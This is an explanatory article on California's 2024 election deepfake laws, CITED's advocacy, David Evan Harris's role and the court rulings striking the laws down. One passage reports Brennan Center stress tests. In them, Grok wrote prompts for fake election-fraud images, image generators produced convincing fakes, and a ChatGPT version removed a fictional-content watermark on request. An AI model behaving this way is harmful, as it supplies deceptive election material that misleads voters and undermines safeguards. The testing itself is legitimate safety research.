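# David Evan Harris on AI deepfakes and California's election integrity laws

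## Who David Evan Harris is and what he warned about

David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to manage researchers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Since leaving Meta around early 2023, he has worked mostly on public policy, especially laws about AI and elections. He contributed to a package of 2024 California bills on deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with software so that they falsely appear to show a real person or event. AB 2839 banned deceptive election deepfakes, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them. Another bill covered marking AI content at its source. Harris argued for the package as an advisor to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which sponsored it.

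### From Facebook to Sacramento

Harris was thinking about forged video well before most people could make it. He worked from 2008 to 2018 at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, according to *David Evan Harris*, a profile by CITRIS, a University of California research institute. In 2009 his team there published a report on what might happen if everyone had the computer graphics tools of a Hollywood studio. In mid-2024, he recalled on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that one use they considered was forging evidence of crimes.

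In those years he also believed, too readily by his own account, that a camera phone in every hand would strengthen democracy. Brexit, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Russian interference in the 2016 US election changed his mind. He joined Facebook in 2018 because he thought decisions inside the company would shape democracy's future and saw little prospect of regulation from outside. He first worked on civic tools, including one for contacting elected officials. The company soon moved most of that team, including Harris, to "civic integrity", where he studied interference in countries at risk of civil war, genocide or election manipulation. His last team there was Responsible AI, where he managed researchers working on fairness and governance and tried out early image generators.

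Tech Policy Press' *David Evan Harris*, an undated contributor profile, lists four affiliations alongside the former Meta job: Chancellor's Public Scholar at Berkeley, senior policy advisor at CITED, senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (a Canadian think tank) and senior advisor for AI and elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Harris was still working with the Brennan Center in September 2026, publishing an article with Lawrence Norden, the center's vice president for elections and government.

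On the podcast, Harris said he was part of the CITED team, helped write legislation, and had testified "six or eight times" before California Senate and Assembly committees in about six months. He was also advising European officials on the EU's AI Act during that period. Other people also spoke for CITED, and some of its most dramatic language came from them.

### What CITED is

California Common Cause, a nonprofit that campaigns on democracy issues, launched CITED in November 2023. Jonathan Mehta Stein, then the nonprofit's executive director, explained why in a prologue to the project's first white paper, *Democracy On Edge in the Digital Age* (Gershenzon and Liebert, 2024). He wrote that Congress had not shown it could act. California could, but its legislators had no unbiased source of expertise on AI and disinformation, even though the technology industry was in their state. Stein also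 hoped that a California law would have effects outside the state, as its car emissions standards do. Carmakers build cars to those standards and sell them nationwide because they do not want to make two versions.

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2024), a background paper for a June hearing, likewise describes CITED as a supplier of impartial expertise to policymakers, the press and the public. CITED also sponsored the deepfake bills AB 2839, introduced by Gail Pellerin, and AB 2655, introduced by Marc Berman. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. CITED's two roles were in tension, because a legislator who asked it for neutral advice on these bills was asking an organization that wanted them passed.

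A 2019 California law, AB 730, already prohibited people from distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate with actual malice and an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless it carried a disclaimer. It did not cover fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines. The 2024 bills covered those too. They applied to "materially deceptive content", the statutes' term for digitally created or altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person.

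The white paper discusses two parts of federal law that limited what the state could do. Section 230 generally bars anyone from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects political speech, including a good deal of false political speech, and courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict it. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law, the law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Opponents of such laws usually suggest counterspeech as a less restrictive way to answer false speech, through fact-checks and replies, for example.

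The bill on marking content focused instead on the media files themselves. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, often invisible, that marks it as AI-generated.

### The warning

In 2024, Harris argued that deceptive content had become cheap to make just as the platforms gave up policing it, and that Congress would not step in.

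Like nearly everyone else, he cited an incident in New Hampshire. On the eve of the state's 2024 presidential primary, voters got robocalls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice. The calls urged them to stay out of a write-in campaign for Biden and "save your vote" for the general election, though voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes this as the first known use of a cloned voice on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted commissioning the scheme. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt writes in an article for The Future of Free Speech that the calls went to up to 20,000 voters.

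Harris also pointed to an audio deepfake that circulated during a close election in Slovakia in 2023. In a May 2024 talk, he cited a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which he linked to a brief drop in the stock market. This account of the talk comes from Citizen Portal's *David Harris discusses AI disinformation risks in 2024 elections at California legislature* (2024), a machine-written summary whose wording deserves some caution.

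Harris could speak about the platforms from experience. Two of the teams where he had spent the most time at Meta, civic integrity and Responsible AI, no longer existed by mid-2024. He recalled that Elon Musk had cut Twitter's staff by a widely quoted 81 percent and that Mark Zuckerberg had then praised how lean the company had become. No US law had required Meta to keep the two teams. In Europe, by contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, hire outside auditors and open themselves to researchers. Harris granted that American companies were in a political "minefield", since any step would anger one party or the other, but he did not think that excused them.

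In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI election content, with promises on prevention, detection and labeling. The accord's later history supports Harris. In August 2026, Norden told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press that, as far as he could tell, the accord's website was gone and nobody had recently reported on the companies' progress (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

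In 2023, Harris spent time in Washington asking people he trusted where he could be most useful. They told him California or Brussels. He drew a comparison with privacy law. California passed its consumer privacy act in 2018, and six years later the federal equivalent was still a proposal. He expected Congress to lag behind California on AI and elections too, though he called this a guess.

The robocall is excellent evidence that deception had become cheap, but it has little bearing on content moderation, because the fake went out by telephone, where no Facebook or Twitter team would have seen it.

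### Did deepfakes change elections?

Harris said on the podcast that "we're already seeing elections being impacted". Stein went much further and called AI and disinformation an "existential threat to the 2024 election". The people who disagree mostly accept that the fakes exist but doubt their impact.

Simon and Altay (2025) make the case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They begin with evidence that voters are hard to sway by any method. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet an earlier review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Nine further experiments by the same reviewers also averaged zero. Another team aimed eight months of social media ads at two million persuadable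 voters and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout, views of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. If well-funded professionals achieve so little, a forger with a cheap voice clone probably won't achieve much either. Simon and Altay think that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more in 2024 than AI did, and they worry that the focus on AI draws attention away from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

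This is strong evidence about persuasion, but it applies less well to the New Hampshire call. An advertisement is meant to change what voters want, while the call was meant to change what they believed about the rules, and a loyal Biden supporter was the sort of person it might fool. The sceptics' point about reach still applies, since a fake that reaches 20,000 phones can mislead at most 20,000 people.

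Other findings from the period are consistent with Simon and Altay's. Calvet-Bademunt notes that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of the 2024 British and French elections. GovTech reported on research finding that AI-generated media made up 1 percent of the posts that X users flagged as misleading after ChatGPT's launch. That figure depends on users spotting the fakes, so it could be an underestimate. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told reporters for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that traditional formats were still more effective.

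Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, warn in *Reducing harm from deepfakes* that people who know a problem only from anecdotes can easily overestimate or underestimate it. They were testifying to a state assembly committee about sexual imagery and scams, not elections. Their example is the scam in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. News stories in 2023 said that voice cloning had made it much easier, but reported US losses fell that year from $76 million to $68 million. Even this drop proves little, because nobody had data on how many of the scammers used cloned voices. The same caution applies to Harris's list of incidents, which shows that deepfakes can turn up in an election but not how often they do or what they change.

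AI content was much more common by 2026. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos, 2026) cites Wesleyan Media Project figures showing that campaigns across the United States had spent over $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October, with Republican groups behind about 80 percent of the messages. Much of this content was not meaningfully deceptive. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor and lost, fought as a gladiator. A mailer in a San Diego suburb came closer to deception by showing a male school board candidate behind a desk and his female opponent at a bake sale that never happened. The $137 million covers all of these, so it measures how common AI tools have become in campaigns, not how many voters they misled.

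The Brennan Center tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how researchers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers, presented the chatbots with false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud, and pressed them when they disagreed. None of the six endorsed the claims. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him because he had expected flattery and agreement. However, half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark hedged on 22 percent of them and Google's Gemini on 18 percent.

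The Brennan Center team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for pictures that faked evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, wrote them. Every tool the team then tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. One version of ChatGPT would make such a memo only with a watermark calling it fictional and would not remove the watermark, but a faster version removed it on request.

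Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company showed real safety improvements when the team repeated the image tests on six generators in October. That company appears to be OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. As a rough baseline, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in *Fake Image Factories* that an earlier set of image generators, tested with 40 prompts, produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. The two studies used different prompts and products, so they do not establish a trend.

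The chatbots were also poor at recognizing fakes, including their own. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most of them did not look for the digital labels that California began to require in August 2026. According to Norden, Gemini did read the labels, and its answers improved.

Harris drew on tests of six models for the September article. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) argue that people can easily get around the companies' election safeguards. The title suggests some adjustment since 2024. The Fulcrum presents the same analysis in *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), which opens with the observation that 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election.

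A case in Texas then showed these weaknesses in combination. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The chatbots in the Brennan Center study had rejected old, much-debunked conspiracy theories, but this story was new. Norden had agreed with Hendrix in August that new claims were the greater worry.

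These studies measured what the tools will make, what campaigns spent and what chatbots repeat, but not the effect on votes. Their results seem to support Harris's warning about supply, but there is much less evidence for his claim about impact. A law may be justified even without a swung election, since a voter who stays home because of a fake call is harmed whoever wins. But a state that defends a speech restriction under strict scrutiny has to explain why counterspeech would not have been enough, and a handful of vivid incidents is weak evidence for that.

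## AB 2839: the ban on deceptive election deepfakes

Pellerin introduced AB 2839 on February 15, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 17. Because the legislature had passed it as an urgency measure, it took effect the same day, seven weeks before the presidential election. Fifteen days later, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of it, and in August 2025 he ruled that all of it violated the First Amendment.

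### What the law prohibits

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applies to any "person, committee, or other entity", so an individual with a social media account has the same duties as a campaign. It bans knowingly distributing certain fakes in an advertisement or an "election communication". The second term covers almost any public phone, print, broadcast or online message about a candidate, a ballot measure, the vote count or whether to vote.

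The message must contain materially deceptive content, so adjusting the brightness of a photo does not count. A fake of a candidate is illegal if it shows the candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say and is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of an elections official, a ballot or a voting machine is illegal if it is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the election result. A fake of any other elected official is illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause either kind of harm.

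The distributor must also act with malice, which in this statute means knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding the truth, not acting out of spite. Malice has a similar meaning in defamation cases that public figures bring.

The ban runs for 120 days before a California election. It continues for 60 days afterwards for fakes of elections officials and voting equipment, while officials finish the count. The extension does not cover other elected officials, so a fake of the governor calling the count rigged, released the morning after the election, would apparently be legal.

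AB 2839 allows parody only if it carries the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" where appropriate. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Candidates may use deepfakes of themselves if they add a shorter label, and news organizations may show deepfakes if they make clear that the events did not happen. The law imposes no liability on online platforms, which the legislature addressed in AB 2655.

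Candidates, campaign committees and elections officials can sue, and so can any "recipient", which includes anyone who sees or hears the fake. They can ask for damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the distribution. Courts must give these cases priority, but plaintiffs have to prove them by clear and convincing evidence. The law has no criminal penalties.

### The robocall and the parody

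If someone had sent the New Hampshire robocall to Californians on the eve of their own primary, any voter who answered could have sued under AB 2839. The call urged people to skip an election, which made it an election communication. The voice would have fooled a reasonable listener, and the man who commissioned the call knew Biden had not said the words. An injunction would probably have come too late, so damages would have been the main remedy.

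The statute fits even this case a little awkwardly, because it has no category for lies about how voting works. The call would qualify because keeping Biden's supporters at home hurts his prospects. In its findings, the legislature also imagines a robocall in the governor's voice telling millions of people that their voting site has changed. The ban would cover that call only if it also hurt a candidate or falsely undermined confidence in the result.

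Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a video on July 26, 2024, 102 days before the election. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describe it on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, as a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice says she was picked as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody. Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was one, and it drew more than 100 million views, according to Kohls's complaint. Newsom said the video should be illegal.

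If Kohls had posted the video after the law took effect, most of the elements of a violation would have been easy to prove. Kamala Harris never said those words, and Kohls knew it because he had made the narration himself. The malice requirement protects people who share a fake by mistake, but it does not separate satire from fraud, because every parodist who clones a voice also knows the words are fake.

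It is harder to say whether a reasonable person would have taken the video as authentic. In 2024 the state's lawyers told the court that a voter could have thought it was real, but when Mendez asked in August 2025 whether the law covered the video, they took no position.

### How the bill came to cover parody

The bill was five months old when Kohls posted his video, so the video cannot have prompted it. But legislators changed the text considerably between February and September. *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Elections for an April hearing, describes an early version that can be compared with the final law and with AB 730, the 2019 law on deepfakes of candidates.

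| | AB 730 (2019) | AB 2839 in April 2024 | AB 2839 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the fake shows | Candidates | Candidates, elected officials, elections officials, voting equipment | Same as April |
| Period | 60 days before an election | 120 days before; 60 days after for elections officials and equipment | Same as April |
| Parody | Exempt | Exempt | Legal only with a label |
| State of mind | Malice, plus intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to influence an election or raise funds | Knowledge or recklessness |
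| Who may sue | The candidate in the fake | Recipients, candidates, committees, elections officials | Same as April |

The April version listed television, radio, telephone, text messages and print, but not the internet. CITED's letter of support described the bill's targets as "offline deepfakes". The final law added the internet and removed the exemption for parody. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which is not a neutral source, attributes the removal of the exemption to legislators working with Newsom's office. The April version would have excluded Kohls's videos both because they were online and because they were parody, but the final law covered videos like his.

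Some amendments narrowed the bill by adding the requirement of likely harm and dropping a presumption that anyone distributing a deliberately altered file knew it was false.

The committee's staff correctly predicted that a First Amendment challenge would depend on whether the law was narrowly tailored. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill because it burdened people who merely republished someone else's fake.

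### CITED's defense

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) set out its case in its *First Amendment Notes* soon after Newsom signed the bill. The notes have no byline, so they are the organization's argument and not a statement by Harris.

CITED first argued that the law covers only content that would deceive a reasonable person, a standard courts have long applied, so cartoons, jokes and obvious satire are safe. The malice requirement protects anyone who shares a fake innocently. Parody realistic enough to fool people remains legal if it carries a label saying it was manipulated. The ban applies only around elections, when the risk is greatest, and carries no criminal penalties. CITED gave the New Hampshire robocall as its example and concluded that "only bad actors" needed to worry, because the law reached only fakes "intended to deceive".

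That conclusion goes further than the text supports, because AB 2839, unlike AB 730, does not require an intent to deceive. A satirist who used a very good voice clone could break the law even if they hoped everyone would recognize it as satire.

CITED had also argued to the legislature that disclosure was not enough for the worst disinformation, and that the state had to keep it from entering the "information ecosystem". This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with strict scrutiny.

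### Kohls v. Bonta

Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed the bill. On October 2, 2024, Mendez granted a preliminary injunction against all of the law except the rule about spoken disclosures in audio-only messages. California did not appeal. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California blogger, later joined the case, and both sides asked for judgment without a trial. On August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*.

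He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened them, and he cited the robocall. So California lost because of the remedy it chose, not because of doubts about whether deepfakes change votes.

AB 2839 regulates speech based on its topic, and both sides agreed that strict scrutiny therefore applied. Mendez also found that the law favored one viewpoint. It bans a fake that makes a candidate look corrupt but allows an equally false one that makes the same candidate look heroic. It also has less strict rules for some speakers, including broadcasters and candidates who make fakes of themselves.

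The state replied that the First Amendment leaves much of what the law covers unprotected. The Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) lists defamation, fraud on voters and deepfakes from foreign actors as examples. In it, the state's lawyers argued that Mendez could strike down the whole law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state that compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness.

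Mendez used EPIC's brief against the state, because EPIC had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and only people harmed by a lie can sue for defamation. AB 2839 requires only that harm be reasonably likely, and it lets almost anyone sue. Mendez also held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint fails even if some of its uses would be constitutional. The viewpoint finding is debatable. Defamation law also covers damaging lies but not flattering ones, so the finding seems to depend on AB 2839 falling outside the traditional exceptions.

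Mendez thought California had resorted to censorship without first trying less restrictive means. Candidates could already sue for defamation or under privacy and copyright law. The legislature could have allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, which is close to what AB 730 did. It could also have targeted voter intimidation or provably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or paid for public education about AI.

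The state had a good reply on defamation law, which does little about a fake of a voting machine, but a weaker answer to the idea of a law about voting procedures. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections, California already bans false information about who may vote and about the dates, times and places of voting. The robocall's "save your vote" message was a different kind of lie, but a short amendment banning lies about how voting works might have covered it without affecting Kohls. The robocall is therefore a poor argument for a law as broad as AB 2839, even though it is the best example of the need for one.

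The state called the parody label a safe harbor. Its lawyers argued that most parody fools nobody and needs no label, and that a worried satirist could add one without spoiling the joke, since parody works only if the audience recognizes it. They asked the court to judge the label requirement under a more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosure rules. They also pointed out that Musk's repost omitted the word "parody," which was in Kohls's title. A label inside the video would have remained when it was reposted.

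The point about Musk is the best one in the state's brief, but it supports only a smaller label. Mendez found that the required text would fill the whole screen in many cases and would "kill the joke". He applied strict scrutiny because the state was requiring creators to add words to their work. He rejected the state's suggestion to strike only the font-size rule because satire would still need a label while more harmful fakes would not. On similar grounds, he struck down the audio rule that he had spared in October.

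The law is vague because nobody can say reliably what is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. Mendez imagined a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else. The state answered that distributors know whether they have altered a video, and that judges routinely decide what a reasonable person would believe. Neither answer helps, because someone can know that a video is fake without knowing whether it will lose the candidate votes. Counsel's refusal to say whether the law covered Kohls's video further weakened the state's defense.

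### Does counterspeech work?

Each side had an expert on this, and the state's was Alvarez (not to be confused with *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 Supreme Court case that protected some deliberate lies). Alvarez's evidence was that political deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. They can also spread faster than corrections, and many travel through encrypted messages and private groups, where officials cannot see or rebut them.

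John Ayers, an expert for the plaintiffs, answered that crowdsourced corrections such as X's Community Notes, along with the chatbot Grok, were already working at scale. According to the *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), which the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom filed in the related appeal over AB 2655, Ayers also argued that calling out a falsehood changes how people respond to it, while suppressing it can make it more attractive. Christopher Lucas, another of the plaintiffs' experts, cited studies that found small or statistically insignificant effects from deepfakes. The brief quotes California's expert as accepting that research on those effects is limited and that media literacy helps people spot fakes.

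Mendez sided with Ayers, finding no substantial evidence that milder methods would fail. But the two experts were largely answering different questions. Ayers's evidence, as Mendez quoted it, showed that people are adopting the tools, not that a correction undoes the damage. Community Notes also cannot be attached to phone calls, and Grok's record in the Brennan Center's tests makes it an odd choice of safeguard.

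If a fake keeps influencing people after they have seen it, as Alvarez's evidence suggests, a lawsuit filed afterward also comes too late. AB 2839 could have prevented that harm only by deterring people from releasing fakes, and a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous troll has little to fear from a California civil suit. The state lost because strict scrutiny required it to prove that the alternatives would fail, and the expert evidence was evenly balanced.

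### Whom the judgment protects

Mendez's order is much narrower than his opinion. It bars Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. It does not remove the statute from the Elections Code. Another satirist could cite the ruling as persuasive authority but would have no injunction protecting them. A candidate or an offended viewer would be most likely to sue them, and the order does not name either.

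California did not appeal this judgment, as Alliance Defending Freedom noted in its brief. The state's September 2025 appeal to the Ninth Circuit has caused some confusion, but the questions in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) concern only AB 2655.

### Later bills and other states

Legislators returned to the same section of the code in 2025 with AB 502. It passed two Assembly committees and the full Assembly with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2025). The committees voted in March and April, after the first injunction but months before the final judgment, so they could not have known Mendez's full reasoning. A version that met his objections would probably have to drop the test of "electoral prospects", stop bystanders from suing and exempt parody.

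AB 2355, by Wendy Carrillo, took a milder approach. Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 2839, and Kohls's suit did not challenge it. As the Assembly committee described it in April 2024, the bill required political advertisements made wholly or partly with AI to carry a disclaimer saying so. The requirement depends on how an ad was made, regardless of whom it hurts, so it avoids the viewpoint problem. It also fits the campaign-finance precedents better than requiring a label on a comedian's video does. But it still compels political speech, and Mendez wrote that even a pure transparency rule gets strict scrutiny when it compels such speech.

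Similar laws in other states have also faced legal challenges. A federal judge blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new law. Kohls and a state legislator have challenged Minnesota's law. These rulings against the states come from trial courts, which do not bind judges elsewhere, and the statutes vary. Shapanka sees no consensus emerging among them in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

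## AB 2655: the duty on platforms to remove and label

AB 2839 poses little threat to anonymous and foreign posters. AB 2655, which Newsom signed on the same day, instead requires platforms to remove or label deepfakes, whoever posted them. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2025, but the state has never enforced it. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 barred it, and California has appealed.

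### How the law works

AB 2655 applies to public websites and apps that had at least one million California users in the previous twelve months, including social networks, video sites, search engines and advertising networks. X and the video site Rumble qualify. Truth Social and Parler are too small, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents Rumble and the Babylon Bee.

The process starts when a user reports a post. Each platform must give California residents an easy way to report posts, and within 36 hours it must tell the person what it has or hasn't done. If the post meets the law's tests, the platform must act immediately, and no later than 72 hours after the report.

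| | Remove | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fakes of candidates that are likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances; fakes of elections officials or other elected officials that are likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | The same fakes outside the removal period; other materially deceptive content in an advertisement or election communication |
| Period | 120 days before an election through election day; 60 days after for elections officials | Six months before an election through election day; 60 days after for some content, including fakes of elections officials, ballots and voting machines |

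The label on a video must read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", and users must be able to click on it for an explanation. Once a platform has removed a fake, it must also remove any close copies that it discovers or that someone points out.

A platform breaks the removal and labeling rules only if it knows that a post meets the tests or recklessly disregards that fact. This knowledge test applies to the platform, so a platform must also remove a fake that someone shared innocently. In its notes on both laws, which Common Cause published, CITED wrote that AB 2655 applies only to content distributed with malice, but the enacted text does not require malice.

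AB 2655 exempts satire and parody but does not define either term. Unlike AB 2839, it does not require them to be labeled. News sites may publish deepfakes with a disclosure, and candidates may post labeled deepfakes of themselves.

A candidate, elected official or elections official who has reported a post can sue if the platform misses a deadline or they disagree with its response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can also sue. Courts must give these cases priority, but they can only order the platform to comply, not award damages. Ordinary users can report posts but cannot sue, and the law provides no way to challenge a wrongful removal.

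### The mayor and the bribe

CITED's main example was a deepfake, posted on TikTok just before election day, of a local mayor "caught on tape" taking a bribe. Suppose a user reports it at noon on the Sunday before a Tuesday election. TikTok has until midnight on Monday to reply and until noon on Wednesday, after the polls have closed, to remove the video. A conscientious platform would move faster, but if TikTok took the full 36 hours and then refused, the mayor would need a court order on election day.

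The law also probably would not require TikTok to remove the video at all. As X Corp. points out in its appeal brief, the law defines candidates as people running for president, vice president, Congress or state office. That definition excludes a mayor seeking re-election. A mayor is an elected official, but platforms must remove a fake of an elected official only if it influences a California election and is likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome. A video of a mayor taking cash from a property developer would damage the mayor without giving anyone a reason to doubt the count.

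TikTok would have to remove the post only if the mayor were running for the State Assembly or the bribe were payment for rigging the vote. Otherwise it would at most have to label the post, and only if the post counted as an advertisement or election communication. CITED may have had an earlier draft of the bill in mind, since the Assembly elections committee assumed in April 2024 that platforms would have to keep track of candidates in small local races.

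CITED's second example, in which a fake county elections official announces right after election day that the voting machines were all hacked, fits the law much better. The removal period for fakes of elections officials has not ended by then, and the video clearly undermines confidence in the result.

### Why platforms?

CITED wanted a fast way to stop the worst fakes from spreading in the weeks when they could do the most damage. The argument for involving platforms is mostly that they can remove every copy they find, while a lawsuit against one speaker does nothing about the copies other people have already reposted.

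Harris's broader argument was that Meta had been free to dissolve his old teams, and that a legal duty would make moderation harder to abandon. His experience is a good reason to put some legal duty on platforms, but it doesn't show that the one in AB 2655 was right. The EU's Digital Services Act, which he contrasted with the American situation, regulates how platforms manage risk across their services. AB 2655 would instead have required platforms to decide on individual posts by a deadline, and politicians could have sued over those decisions.

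Legislators softened the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) analyzes the June version, which the League of Women Voters of California supported. That version required platforms to detect and block deceptive posts without waiting for a report and held them responsible for what they should have known. Its labeling period began a year before an election.

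The original February bill said it would not alter platforms' immunity under Section 230, but legislators removed that statement from the next version. The Senate committee expected a legal challenge based on Section 230.

### Can platforms tell what is fake?

Industry groups and the ACLU told legislators that no technology could determine whether content was "materially deceptive". Even with a perfect AI detector, a platform would need to know whether the person in the video was a candidate, when the election was, whether the event had really happened and whether the fake was likely to take votes from anyone. The Assembly elections committee's staff warned that making these judgments at scale would be much harder than making them one at a time in court.

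One of X's examples is a five-second clip of JD Vance that Kamala Harris's campaign account posted in August 2024. In it, Vance says that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". Vance said every word in the clip, but the edit reverses his meaning. No detector can settle whether it is still an "authentic record", because that depends on language and context.

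The companies' figures are less persuasive. X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year and received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, while Rumble's human reviewers face 12,000 new hours of video a day. But a platform would have to assess only the posts that Californians reported as election fakes, plus copies of those it had removed. Mendez also accepted that the 2026 elections would involve at least 866 "candidates", but X's breakdown shows that 539 of these are county and city clerks, who are elections officials. The companies had a stronger argument about "elected official", which the law leaves undefined and which could include hundreds of thousands of people nationwide.

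The second objection is that platforms would remove too much. They could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, and a campaign could report its opponent's attack ads hoping that a cautious moderator would delete them. Rumble said it would have to remove or label reported posts in all but the clearest cases. A technology trade association compared the bill to the federal copyright takedown system, under which, it said, platforms "err in taking down" material to avoid liability.

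These are predictions by interested parties, and they can't be checked because the law never operated. Two features of AB 2655 would have reduced the pressure. A platform that honestly misjudged a post would not have broken the removal rule, and a platform that lost in court would have owed legal fees but not damages. But a single video is rarely worth a legal bill to a platform, so the objection seems right about doubtful cases.

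Many of them would involve satire, despite the exemption. The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources before concluding that a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" had no basis in fact. AB 2655 does not cover written articles, but a moderator with 36 hours and a queue of reports would probably do worse than Snopes when judging videos.

Labeling is easier to defend than removal, because a post labeled by mistake stays up. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris is still on YouTube, with the notice "altered or synthetic content".

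### The Section 230 ruling

Kohls, represented by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, sued on September 17, 2024. The Babylon Bee and Rickert followed on September 30, X on November 14 and Rumble on November 27. Mendez combined the four cases. In November the state agreed to pause enforcement, and it later extended the pause to October 2025.

Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are online services or that their users provide the posts, so the only question under Section 230 was whether AB 2655 treats the companies as the publishers of those posts.

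Mendez held that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230 because deciding whether to take down a post is a basic part of publishing. He compared adding a label to editing, and he struck down the reporting system because it existed to support removal and labeling. He also relied on a separate part of Section 230 that protects companies when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material. He said "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

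His reasoning is strongest on removal. It is weaker on labels, because a label is arguably the platform's own statement and not the user's content. The provision about tools also fits AB 2655 poorly, because it protects companies that offer tools, while AB 2655 would have penalized companies for not offering a good enough one.

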